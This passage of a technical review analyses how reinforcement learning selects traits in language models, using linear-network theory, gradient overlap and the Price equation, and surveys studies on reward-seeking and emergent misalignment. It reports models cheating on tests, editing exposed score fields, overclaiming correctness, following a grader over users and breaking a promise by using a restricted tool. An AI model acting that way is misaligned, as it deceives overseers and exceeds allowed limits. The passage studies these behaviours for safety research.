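The second equation has an extra factor of $u$ because the network earns the reward only as often as it takes the right action. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces long plateaus in reinforcement learning to this factor. The factor also makes the starting probability far more important. The table gives the time until the network picks the right action with probability one half. The units are arbitrary, so times can be compared only within a column. The last column is for GRPO in its usual form, which divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group.

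| Starting probability | Correct answer supplied | Reward | Reward, divided by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 |

Making the right action ten times rarer adds a little over two units of time to the wait when the network learns from correct answers, but makes the wait about ten times as long when it learns from reward. When $u$ is small, the reward equation gives $du/dt \approx u^2$, and a linear network reaches that exponent of 2 only in the limit of infinitely many layers.

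When a network is trained on reward, the correlation matrix and its modes are also no longer fixed, because the policy determines which actions appear in the data and how often. One can still calculate which directions matter for the current policy, but those directions change as the policy changes.

### Success has to happen first

In the equation, any rewarded action with a probability above zero becomes at least slightly more likely. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, and if none earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes this in a simulated auction, where most runs with one combination of initial weights and nonlinearity stayed at zero reward from the start.

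Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much success reinforcement learning needs. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Sometimes the key has stopped working for good, and the best choice after a few failures is to switch to a hammer. They then used reinforcement learning that compared attempts at the same puzzle in groups. If every attempt in a group fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

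A run's chance of learning to switch depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which the researchers calculated before training. An expected 10 such groups gave a 10% chance, about 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. When only 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data showed the switch, no run learned it on the normal training budget, and training made switching even rarer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

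The puzzles had nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine rules. In 138 it learned to switch on none, and in only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The models had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and success on any rule reinforced it. A behavior that helps on many tasks can therefore be learned from its combined successes, even if it is too rare to be learned from any one task alone.

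Two solvable models show how quickly the wait grows when success is rare. In *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a single-layer network makes $T$ two-way choices in a row and earns a reward only if all of them are right. An untrained network succeeds with probability $2^{-T}$, or once in 4,096 attempts for 12 choices. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) gives an approximation for early training, which implies that the wait grows roughly as $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$, so going from 6 choices to 12 makes it about 26 times as long.

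In the other, by Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, an agent moves toward a target in a series of steps and earns most of its reward for ending up close to it. Let $E$ be the squared distance between the target and the agent's average endpoint, measured in target widths. Ignoring the small cost of moving,

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto -E\,e^{-E/2}.$$

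An agent that starts 4.5 target widths away takes about 56 times as long to learn as one that starts 3.2 away. The number of steps in the journey makes almost no difference.

This result differs from the one for longer series of choices because the two models reward different things. In the model by Patel and colleagues, each extra choice is another chance to fail, so longer episodes make success rarer as well as delaying the reward. In the pursuit model, only the sum of the steps matters, so an error in one step can make up for an error in another. In both models, learning slows because only a small share of behavior earns a reward, not because the reward arrives later.

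Vastola and Rajan also studied a version in which the target's position depends on features that differ from episode to episode. Learning can be faster when these features vary a lot. The weights that respond to them first move away from their best values, which spreads out the agent's endpoints and produces more hits. The learning time then grows as a power of the initial distance instead of exponentially. The model's policy is linear and uses separate weights for each time step, so the result may not carry over to networks that reuse their weights across time steps.

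### Whether many tasks form one mode

For each task $k$, let $g_k$ be the gradient of its expected reward, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that reward fastest. Schaul and colleagues measure how two tasks affect each other by $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A small step along one task's gradient also helps the other task if $\rho$ is positive, has no immediate effect on it if $\rho$ is zero, and harms it if $\rho$ is negative. The cosines for all pairs of tasks form a matrix with 1s on the diagonal, and this matrix has modes, as does the overlap matrix for the canary, salmon, oak and rose.

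If every pair among $n$ tasks has the same positive overlap $\rho$, the strongest mode is a shared one that gives all the tasks equal weight. Its eigenvalue is $1+(n-1)\rho$, and every other eigenvalue is $1-\rho$. For 100 tasks with an overlap of 0.05, the shared mode has an eigenvalue of 5.95 and the other 99 have 0.95 each. The shared mode is by far the strongest, but it accounts for only about 6% of the eigenvalues' total of 100. Adding tasks doesn't raise this share. With 1,000 tasks, the shared eigenvalue is about 51, or 5% of the total.

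That share understates the effect on training, because training adds the gradients together. Suppose the overlap comes from a single behavior that helps on every task. Each task's gradient then has 5% of its squared length in the direction of that behavior and the rest in a direction specific to that task. Because only the common parts line up when the gradients are added, the common behavior accounts for 34% of the squared length of the combined step with 10 tasks, 84% with 100 and 98% with 1,000. A behavior that matters little to any one task can therefore dominate the update.

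The pattern of overlaps matters as much as their size. If the tasks form ten groups of ten, with an overlap of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the average overlap is 0.045, almost the same as before. But there are now ten equally strong modes, each with an eigenvalue of 5.5, and none covers all the tasks. If each group has its own useful behavior, each behavior accounts for 9% of the combined step. What looks to a person like one behavior, such as "gathering resources", might therefore be ten different ones in the weights.

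The shared mode vanishes if the useful action changes sign with context. If a behavior raises the reward on half the tasks and lowers it by as much on the others, as spending freely might if some tasks had strict budgets, its contributions to the combined step cancel. The matrix still has an eigenvalue of 5.95, but the corresponding mode is now a contrast between the two halves, which a network can learn only through weights that respond to the context. With a 60–40 split, the contributions cancel only partly, and the behavior accounts for 17% of the combined step instead of 84%.

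These figures describe one small step from one policy, not a whole training run. The gradients change in direction and length as the weights move. By the reward equation, a task that the network solves half the time has a gradient about 25 times as long as an otherwise similar task that it solves 1% of the time. This difference in length affects the combined step but not the cosines. Early in training, the update therefore mostly reflects the tasks that the network can already partly do, and the other tasks may not share a direction common to those.

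In Vastola and Rajan's model, a matrix of the same form governs a whole phase of training. Once the agent comes close enough to hit the target regularly, one large eigenvalue controls how fast it corrects its endpoint, which depends on every step. Many small, equal eigenvalues control how fast it corrects the differences between steps. The agent therefore first learns to reach the target and later straightens its path. However, this result covers only one task, because the steps all share a single reward.

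*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a comparable order when the goal varies. A simulated agent searched for cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the others. It first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese.

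### When tasks interfere

Schaul and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for two tasks with a negative overlap. There are two contexts and two actions, and each context has a different right action. The network has one weight for each context and one shared weight that makes the first action more likely everywhere. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of the right action in each context, the overlap is always $-\frac{1}{2}$, and

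$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2q_1^2 - q_1q_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2q_2^2 - q_1q_2, \qquad q_k = J_k(1-J_k).$$

If the network initially chooses the right action 10% of the time in the first context and 3% in the second, $J_1$ rises at a rate of 0.014 while $J_2$ falls at a rate of 0.0009, although training rewards both equally. Once the network has nearly mastered the first context, $q_1$ approaches zero and performance in the second can recover. By then the success rate in the second context is lower than at the start, so progress is very slow. Schaul and colleagues call this combination of interference and self-generated data "ray interference".

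Removing either ingredient makes long plateaus much less likely. There were no plateaus when the researchers supplied the correct answers, even though the overlap was still $-\frac{1}{2}$, or when the network learned from random actions instead of its own. There were few when each context had its own network, which removes the interference. When eight contexts shared one network, it typically made progress on about three, then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Rabinowitz's five-context setup had the same ingredients.

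Here the network first learns the context with the higher initial success rate, even though that context isn't more common, more highly rewarded or more widely shared. A staircase in a reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning its modes in order of strength. Schaul and colleagues note that their curves resemble those of deep linear networks, but call their explanation speculative, partly because it is unclear whether linear modes undo each other's progress. The slow start also has a different cause in the mode equation, where it comes from small weights in the other layer rather than a shortage of successful attempts.

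If both contexts have the *same* right action, the overlap becomes $+\frac{1}{2}$ and the minus signs in the equations become plus signs. From the same starting point, $J_2$ then rises at a rate of 0.0043, with about 60% of that coming from the first context. This supports the idea that shared behavior has an advantage under reward, but the help is temporary. When the first context reaches 99%, its contribution at the same $J_2$ is a ninth of what it was, so the second context has to make the rest of its gains mostly from its own successes.

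### Early successes crowd out alternatives

Competition also occurs within a single task when several actions earn a reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived an equation for the ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j.$$

The advantage $A_i$ of outcome $i$ is how far its reward exceeds the current average. If two outcomes have the same reward, their advantages are equal, and the more common one extends its lead only because it is more common. Sinha and colleagues conclude that training inevitably settles on one outcome, with the ratio between outcomes growing exponentially.

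The more common outcome does pull ahead, but its lead need not grow exponentially. Suppose one outcome starts at 20% and another at 10%, both with a reward of 1, and the remaining 70% of attempts earn nothing. In the solution to the equation, the ratio between the two outcomes rises from 2 to 10 after about 33 units of time. By then only 2% of attempts fail, so the advantages have nearly disappeared, and the ratio doesn't reach 100 until about 2,900 units. A training run of ordinary length could well end with both outcomes still present.

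Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one, while the corrected version covered all four.

Geodesic, a group that studies how a language model's traits before reinforcement learning affect what it learns, used the same kind of equation in 2026 for actions with unequal rewards. In its example, a model can do a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If the model starts out taking the faithful approach in 10% of attempts and cheating in 1%, the initial push toward the faithful approach is about eight times as strong, despite its lower reward. In the idealized equations, the model always comes to favor the action with the highest reward eventually, so enough training still leads to cheating. With small batches of attempts, runs from the same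 starting point reached different outcomes because of luck in the first few steps.

Geodesic applied the same reasoning to motives. If two motives produce the same behavior in training, they receive the same reward, so the one that is more common at the start increases its lead over the other. The reward curve is the same whichever motive leads. But all these examples involve one task, and Geodesic lists extending them to many tasks as an open problem.

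### The "Physics of RL" model

The 2026 blog post *Physics of RL* proposes a toy model of reward-seeking across many tasks, which it calls environments. Reward-seeking means habitually reasoning about how to get a high reward and then acting on that reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have tried to measure it in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. *Physics of RL* adds that its model could equally describe other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as seeking power as a means to an end.

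In environment $i$, a fraction $\pi_i$ of attempts involve reward-seeking. These earn an average reward of $r_i$, the reward-seeking skill. The other attempts earn $\ell_i$, the local skill, which comes from habits that suit that environment. The expected reward is

$$J_i = \pi_ir_i + (1-\pi_i)\ell_i.$$

Each of the three quantities is an S-shaped function of an underlying number: $z_i$ for the propensity $\pi_i$, $x_i$ for $r_i$ and $y_i$ for $\ell_i$. If these numbers follow the policy gradient and part of each gain carries over to other environments, then

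$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \alpha_z\sum_j C^z_{ij}\,\pi_j(1-\pi_j)(r_j-\ell_j),$$

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha_x\sum_j C^x_{ij}\,\pi_j\,r_j(1-r_j), \qquad \frac{dy_i}{dt} = \alpha_y\sum_j C^y_{ij}\,(1-\pi_j)\,\ell_j(1-\ell_j).$$

The $\alpha$'s are learning speeds, which the post calls learnabilities. Each $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of a gain in environment $j$ that transfers to environment $i$, with $C_{ii} = 1$. Reward-seeking spreads while it gets more reward than the local habits do, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

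In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill either by earning more at the start and spreading before the local skill catches up, or by starting with no advantage but improving much faster. Both are difficult when the model's initial propensity to seek reward is tiny, because the model gets so little practice at it.

Adding environments can change whether reward-seeking or local habits win. With $N$ identical environments and the same transfer $c$ between each pair, every learning speed is multiplied by $1+(N-1)c$, the same expression as the top eigenvalue of the gradient-overlap matrix. If reward-seeking transfers and local habits don't, only reward-seeking speeds up. Similarly, a shared pathway wins the pathway race because it learns from every task. Splitting a fixed training budget among the environments slows all learning equally, so it doesn't change which wins if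 training runs to completion.

The critical number of environments is the smallest $N$ at which reward-seeking wins. By a rough calculation, a starting propensity ten times smaller needs about ten times as many environments. This is because, while $\pi$ is small, its growth rate is proportional to $\pi^2$, so the time it needs to grow is inversely proportional to its starting value, whereas the local skill takes about the same time to catch up in every case.

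For example, hold the reward-seeking skill at 0.5, start the local skill at 0.1, set all learning speeds to 1, and let half of each gain in reward-seeking propensity transfer but none of the gains in local skill. To reach half of all attempts before the local skill catches up, reward-seeking needs roughly this many environments:

| Starting propensity | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60 |
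| 0.1% | 570 |
| 0.01% | 5,600 |

In the post's simulations, the critical number likewise formed a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting propensity on logarithmic axes. The line stayed nearly straight when environments differed in starting skills and learning speeds, and when transfer was weaker between less similar environments. As long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills, it became more common as diversity increased.

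The equations track averages, so even a behavior with a propensity of 0.01% grows steadily. The puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a behavior this rare might never start to grow when the number of attempts is finite. More environments would then help partly by providing more chances for an early success, but only if the total number of attempts grew too.

The author calls several of the assumptions strong and unrealistic:

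- Getting better at a task through local habits doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better, or the reverse. (The author expects that a more realistic version, in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skills, would favor reward-seeking.)
- Transfer from different environments simply adds up.
- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't.
- One number captures the tendency to seek reward.

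The model also trains on all environments at once, though the author found similar results when they came in order of difficulty.

Readers raised further objections in the comments. One is that the model includes no penalty for maintaining a skill. If one general skill can replace many local ones, a penalty would favor reward-seeking more than the model does. But if reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skills, a penalty would favor improving those skills directly. Another commenter doubted that reasoning about reward makes good strategies easier to learn, since motives specific to a context might make the best strategy there more obvious.

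The third objection, and the most important for the question of shared structure, is that the equations contain nothing specific to reward-seeking. They favor any behavior that transfers better than its rivals and earns more reward at first. Arithmetic, for example, also transfers well between environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. More diverse training might therefore replace local habits with ordinary competence rather than with reward-seeking.

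The author and one commenter also disagreed about what the model describes. The author said it was meant to contrast taking actions that happen to earn a high reward with thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. The commenter objected that this merges two distinctions: whether an AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence.

The author suggests testing the mathematical model on small language models. Researchers would fine-tune them to set the initial propensity and skill gap, train them first on single environments and then on several, and measure how much transfers. The author considers existing large training runs hopeless for this because nobody could check the assumptions one at a time.

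## Experiments on traits that spread during reinforcement learning

Several groups have measured how traits spread when a language model learns from reward. To match the order found in linear networks, a broad trait must spread to many tasks and become common before habits that suit only a few. This must happen because many tasks reinforce the trait, not because it was common from the start.

### Varied training on a fixed budget

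In December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors at three other organizations introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that change a trait's frequency. They tested it in experiments on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also links variety to reward-seeking.

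Counting practice shows why this is plausible. Suppose that half of every gain in a general strategy carries over to each other environment, while a local habit is useless outside its own. Divide a training budget of 1 equally among the environments:

| Environments | Practice per local habit | Effective practice for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

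On a fixed budget, going from one environment to 100 cuts a local habit's practice by 99% but the general strategy's by only about half. This makes the general strategy more likely to prevail, mainly because the local habits competing with it get so much less practice.

The count leaves out whether either behavior earns any reward, and a strategy too rare to succeed even once gets no useful practice. It also concerns which behavior is likely to dominate when the budget runs out, not which one appears first. A direct test of the prediction would compare training runs with equal budgets and equally difficult tasks but different numbers of environments.

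### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracks traits with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track a trait's average level in a population under natural selection. In a language model, the population is the set of possible outputs, and a training step makes some of them more probable and others less probable.

Let $f$ be an output's trait score, such as 1 if the output flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the output's probability. The average trait level is $T = \mathbb{E}[f]$ before the step and $\mathbb{E}[\omega f]$ after it. Because the probabilities still add up to 1, the average of $\omega$ is 1, and the change is

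$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega f] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f).$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. If training can also change the score of a fixed output, the equation needs a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta f]$. A fixed output's score can change when it is computed from the model's internal activity instead of its text.

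For example, suppose a model has 100 equally likely answers to a question, half of them correct. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.9. If 20 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones are flattering, flattery stays at 40%. If 30 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones are flattering, flattery rises from 40% to 42%, although the reward depended only on correctness. The paper calls this side effect "trait hitchhiking" and compares it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

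For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the covariance can also be written as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f) = \pi(1-\pi)(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the trait's frequency and $\bar\omega_1$ and $\bar\omega_0$ are the average multipliers for outputs with and without it. In the example, this is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times (1.05 - 0.967) = 0.02$. If the gap between the multipliers stayed constant over many small steps, the trait's frequency would follow an S-shaped curve.

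A mode in a linear network follows the same curve. If $p = a/s$ is the fraction of the mode that the network has learned, the mode equation becomes

$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = 2s\,p(1-p).$$

The gap in multipliers thus takes the place of the singular value, but it depends on the current policy, whereas the singular value is a fixed property of the data. For the network that learned a single choice from reward, the gap is proportional to $u(1-u)$, so a rare action has a small gap however high its reward.

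The Price equation can also make broad traits seem to spread faster than they do. If a trait gains ten percentage points on each of 100 tasks, its average across the tasks rises by ten points. If another trait gains ten points on only one task, its average rises by 0.1 points. The first average rises 100 times as fast, even though both traits spread equally fast on the tasks where they help. The linear theory makes the stronger claim that sharing a trait across tasks speeds up its learning on each of them.

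The equation is also an identity, so it holds for any training method. If measured traits match it, the researchers have estimated the probabilities and trait scores accurately, but they haven't confirmed a theory of why those probabilities changed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* presents the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints, not to forecast them.

### Misleading hints and internal features

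The paper's main experiment on text tested whether Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, would learn to copy hints. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. The researchers trained three copies of the model per condition for 100 updates. They then measured how much changing an incorrect hint changed the model's answers to 512 test questions.

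When hints were correct 10% or 25% of the time, the final models ignored them. With four possible answers, 25% is no better than guessing. When hints were correct 50% of the time, one of the three copies learned to follow almost every wrong hint, and two of three did at both 75% and 90%. At the end of training, the estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average.

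The comparison between conditions is more informative than this close match, because it shows that the correlation between hints and correct answers can cause the trait to spread. Results also varied within conditions. Always copying hints that are 50% accurate earns a reward on half of the questions, while the control group learned to answer 99% correctly. One copy of the model still settled on copying hints, but two others trained with equally accurate hints did not. In a linear network with small, balanced weights, the data largely determine the order of learning. Here chance must have mattered as well, perhaps because early successes with copying displaced arithmetic.

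The experiment does not compare a broad habit with a narrow one, because hint-copying and arithmetic both apply to every question.

A second experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. The researchers identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They chose five features that correlated positively with reward at the start, five that correlated negatively and five that had almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the measured layer, so a given text always produced the same feature values. A feature could therefore become more active only if the model wrote different text.

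Features generally rose if their correlation was positive and fell if it was negative. Both groups leveled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The Price estimates predicted the changes at each step with a correlation of 0.98.

This is the closest either experiment comes to evidence about order. The model may have quickly adopted a few general habits, such as a useful way of laying out its work, before learning how to solve particular problems. But the researchers did not label the features, and they excluded any active in fewer than 10% of samples, so the experiment cannot show whether rare features would have changed later. The early plateau might also reflect the small penalty for moving away from the original model, or a weakening link between the features and reward.

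An unwanted trait can also spread without hurting the score that researchers watch. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied shortcuts in four controlled environments, including overclaiming that an answer is correct and changing an exposed score field. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, and some shortcuts spread through further training. So a smooth reward curve is poor evidence that only the intended skill is growing.

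### Whether o3 increasingly followed its grader

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of each o3 checkpoint conflicting information about the grader by fine-tuning them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain feature while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produced the feature.

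Two copies are necessary because documents about a programming style, for example, could make a model use that style more regardless of who was supposed to prefer it. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognize that it was being tested. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer.

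The first test used neutral features of code, such as the choice of single or double quotation marks. The researchers averaged the results for three features across 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap stayed comparatively flat. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at learning from any document.

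The second test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also grew in log-odds, from about 0.75 to 4.2, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the increase. A second evaluation, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

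The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on the grader than the early checkpoint's did, but these figures don't mean that it became dishonest in general. With documents describing a grader that rewards honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did. Both early copies also broke the promise much less often than the early checkpoint had before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more salient, whatever the grader was said to reward.

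The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The grader gap for one coding feature was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. It rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned cheating less thoroughly. They also used supervised training to make copies of gpt-oss-120b favor one authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified that authority each time.

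The documents provide causal evidence about each checkpoint, because the two copies differ only in what the researchers taught them. The evidence about what causes the trend is weaker, because much else changes over a training run. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, researchers would need comparable runs on narrower tasks.

The trend supports the idea that a general strategy can spread under reward, but it doesn't show that broad structure comes first. A strong mode in a linear network rises early, whereas sensitivity to the grader was greater late in this run. The reward equations could explain a late rise if grader-seeking was rare at the start or took time to become useful. To tell whether grader-seeking spread before narrower habits did, researchers would have to measure when those habits spread.

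### The attempt on Olmo 3

In vigji's replication, Olmo 3 showed no comparable rise in sensitivity to the grader after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. So this kind of training does not always produce an effect that the method can detect, but there are several possible explanations for the result.

Olmo 3 may have had too little relevant reinforcement learning. Because rare behaviors spread slowly under reward, a model that seldom thinks about its grader could finish training before thinking about the grader becomes common, even if the same mechanism operates in both models. Training on fewer kinds of environment could have a similar effect.

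Thinking about the grader may also have helped Olmo 3 less. If ordinary problem-solving earned nearly all the available reward, targeting the grader would have had little advantage. If the reward was hard to exploit, that advantage would have stayed small however long training lasted.

Alternatively, the test may have failed to detect reward-seeking. The documents can reveal it only if the model believes them and connects the grader they describe with its current task. A less capable model might have learned habits that score well with its grader without having a concept of a grader that a document could change. Researchers could check this by training a version of Olmo 3 to cheat on tests. If that version showed a large grader gap, the documents and evaluations would be working, and a gap near zero in the ordinary model would be better evidence that it doesn't seek reward.

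Researchers would first have to estimate the trait's starting frequency and reward advantage, then predict when the trait should appear. Otherwise, they could easily attribute any positive result to long, varied training and any negative result to training that was too short.

### Rewarding good behavior in a few domains

Traits that developers want can spread too. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues created realistic conversations in 12 domains to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, for example, a model should retract a medical claim it can't support. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

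On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The researchers also used 53 evaluations that other teams or projects had built independently. The model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

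When a model trains on many domains, it is unclear whether a trait spread between them or the model learned it separately in each one. The researchers ran a version in which the special 5% contained only health conversations. The resulting model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. In the reverse experiment, they excluded health and science from the special data, and the model still beat the baseline on nine of ten evaluations of physical and mental health.

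This is good evidence of transfer between domains, because the extra rewards in the health-only version never applied to the other domains. It doesn't show that the model learned a general trait before any health-specific habits. Both versions also trained on ordinary data from other domains, which may have helped new behavior transfer.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a common tendency in the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. A single component explained 28.2% of the variation across alignment evaluations, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. That component resembles a mode in the linear theory, but it describes differences between finished models rather than patterns in training data. Newer models might also do better on many evaluations simply because they are more capable, which would create a common component even if no single trait had spread in training.

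An outside replication suggests that the effect depends on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, for 100 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 attempts in total. The model improved in domains left out of training and on other alignment tests. Results were much weaker for two newer models, from the Nemotron and Inkling families. The researchers suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models or that the models had less room to improve. Either could limit a trait's reward advantage without reducing the number of tasks on which it helps.

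### Broad and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

A model that learns one kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can begin to behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Much of the original evidence came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. But *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to cheat during reinforcement learning led to wider misalignment.

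Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why the broad tendency appears, using supervised fine-tuning on data such as bad medical advice. A model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine if the researchers penalized changes in its behavior on other subjects. Without the penalty, it tended to learn to behave badly in general. The general solution achieved a lower training loss than the narrow one for the same size of change to the model, and it was less degraded by small disturbances to the model.

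A two-feature linear network can reproduce part of this result. Suppose that every training example contains a broad feature of size 3, such as "someone is asking for advice", and a narrow feature of size 1, such as "the subject is medicine". The correct output is always 1, meaning bad advice. From very small starting weights, the network learns to multiply the features by 0.3 and 0.1:

$$3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1.$$

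For a question about another subject, the narrow feature is absent and the output is still 0.9. The output would be 0.5 if the features had the same size and 0.1 if their sizes were reversed.

If the training data also includes examples from other subjects, for which the correct output is 0, the network must stop using the broad feature and multiply the narrow one by 1. The vector of multipliers in this solution is more than three times as long as in the first. The broad solution has a shorter vector because it uses the larger feature, but it gives wrong outputs outside medicine.

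This explanation differs from the claim that networks learn shared structure first. Before the extra examples are added, both features appear in every example and form a single mode, so there is no broad mode to learn before a narrow one. The training data also doesn't show which feature should determine the answer elsewhere. The outcome depends on the sizes of the features, which in a language model come largely from pretraining. The account by Anguita and colleagues, in which fine-tuning is biased toward features that pretraining already used, is therefore more relevant than the order in which modes are learned.

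The same reasoning could explain the health-only result. If a pretrained model already has a strong general feature for honest behavior, using it more could be an easy way to earn rewards on health questions. However, in reinforcement learning the model has to produce honest answers before training can reward them, so the two-feature calculation covers only part of the process.

### What the experiments recorded about timing

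The linear theory concerns when a network learns each pattern, but most of these studies focus on how far a trait spreads.

| Study | Training behind the trait | Evidence about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-copying, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* | Reward | Repeated measurements, but no narrow habit for comparison |
| Internal features, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* | Reward | Common features leveled off before accuracy did; rare features excluded |
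| o3, Højmark and colleagues | Reward; supervised documents only for the test | Grader-following rose late in the run |
| Olmo 3, vigji | Reward; supervised documents only for the test | Comparison before and after training; no effect found |
| Beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reward | Comparison of trained models |
| Broad misalignment, Soligo, Turner and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Comparison of broad and narrow solutions |

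A direct test would train one model on many tasks and track several traits from the start of training, some useful on every task and others on only a few. The traits would need similar starting frequencies and similar reward advantages on the tasks where they help. Otherwise, differences in starting frequency or reward advantage could be mistaken for an effect of being useful on more tasks.

The researchers would then measure when each trait reached half of its final frequency, for each task separately. They could also calculate each task's gradient at successive checkpoints and see whether the broad trait lies along the strongest direction the gradients share. If it does, and if it spreads sooner on each task as the number of tasks grows, reinforcement learning would closely parallel the linear theory. If the trait spreads only because it was easy for the pretrained model to express, its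 timing should depend much less on the number of tasks.

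## Whether what is learned early persists

A pattern that a network learns early matters to the finished model only if later training leaves it in place. The mode equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for a two-layer linear network also covers patterns that stop being useful. Suppose that the network has learned a mode with strength $a_0$, and that the data then change so that the mode's input pattern still occurs but no longer predicts any output. The singular value drops to zero, which leaves

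$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = -2a^2, \qquad a(t) = \frac{a_0}{1 + 2a_0t/\tau}.$$

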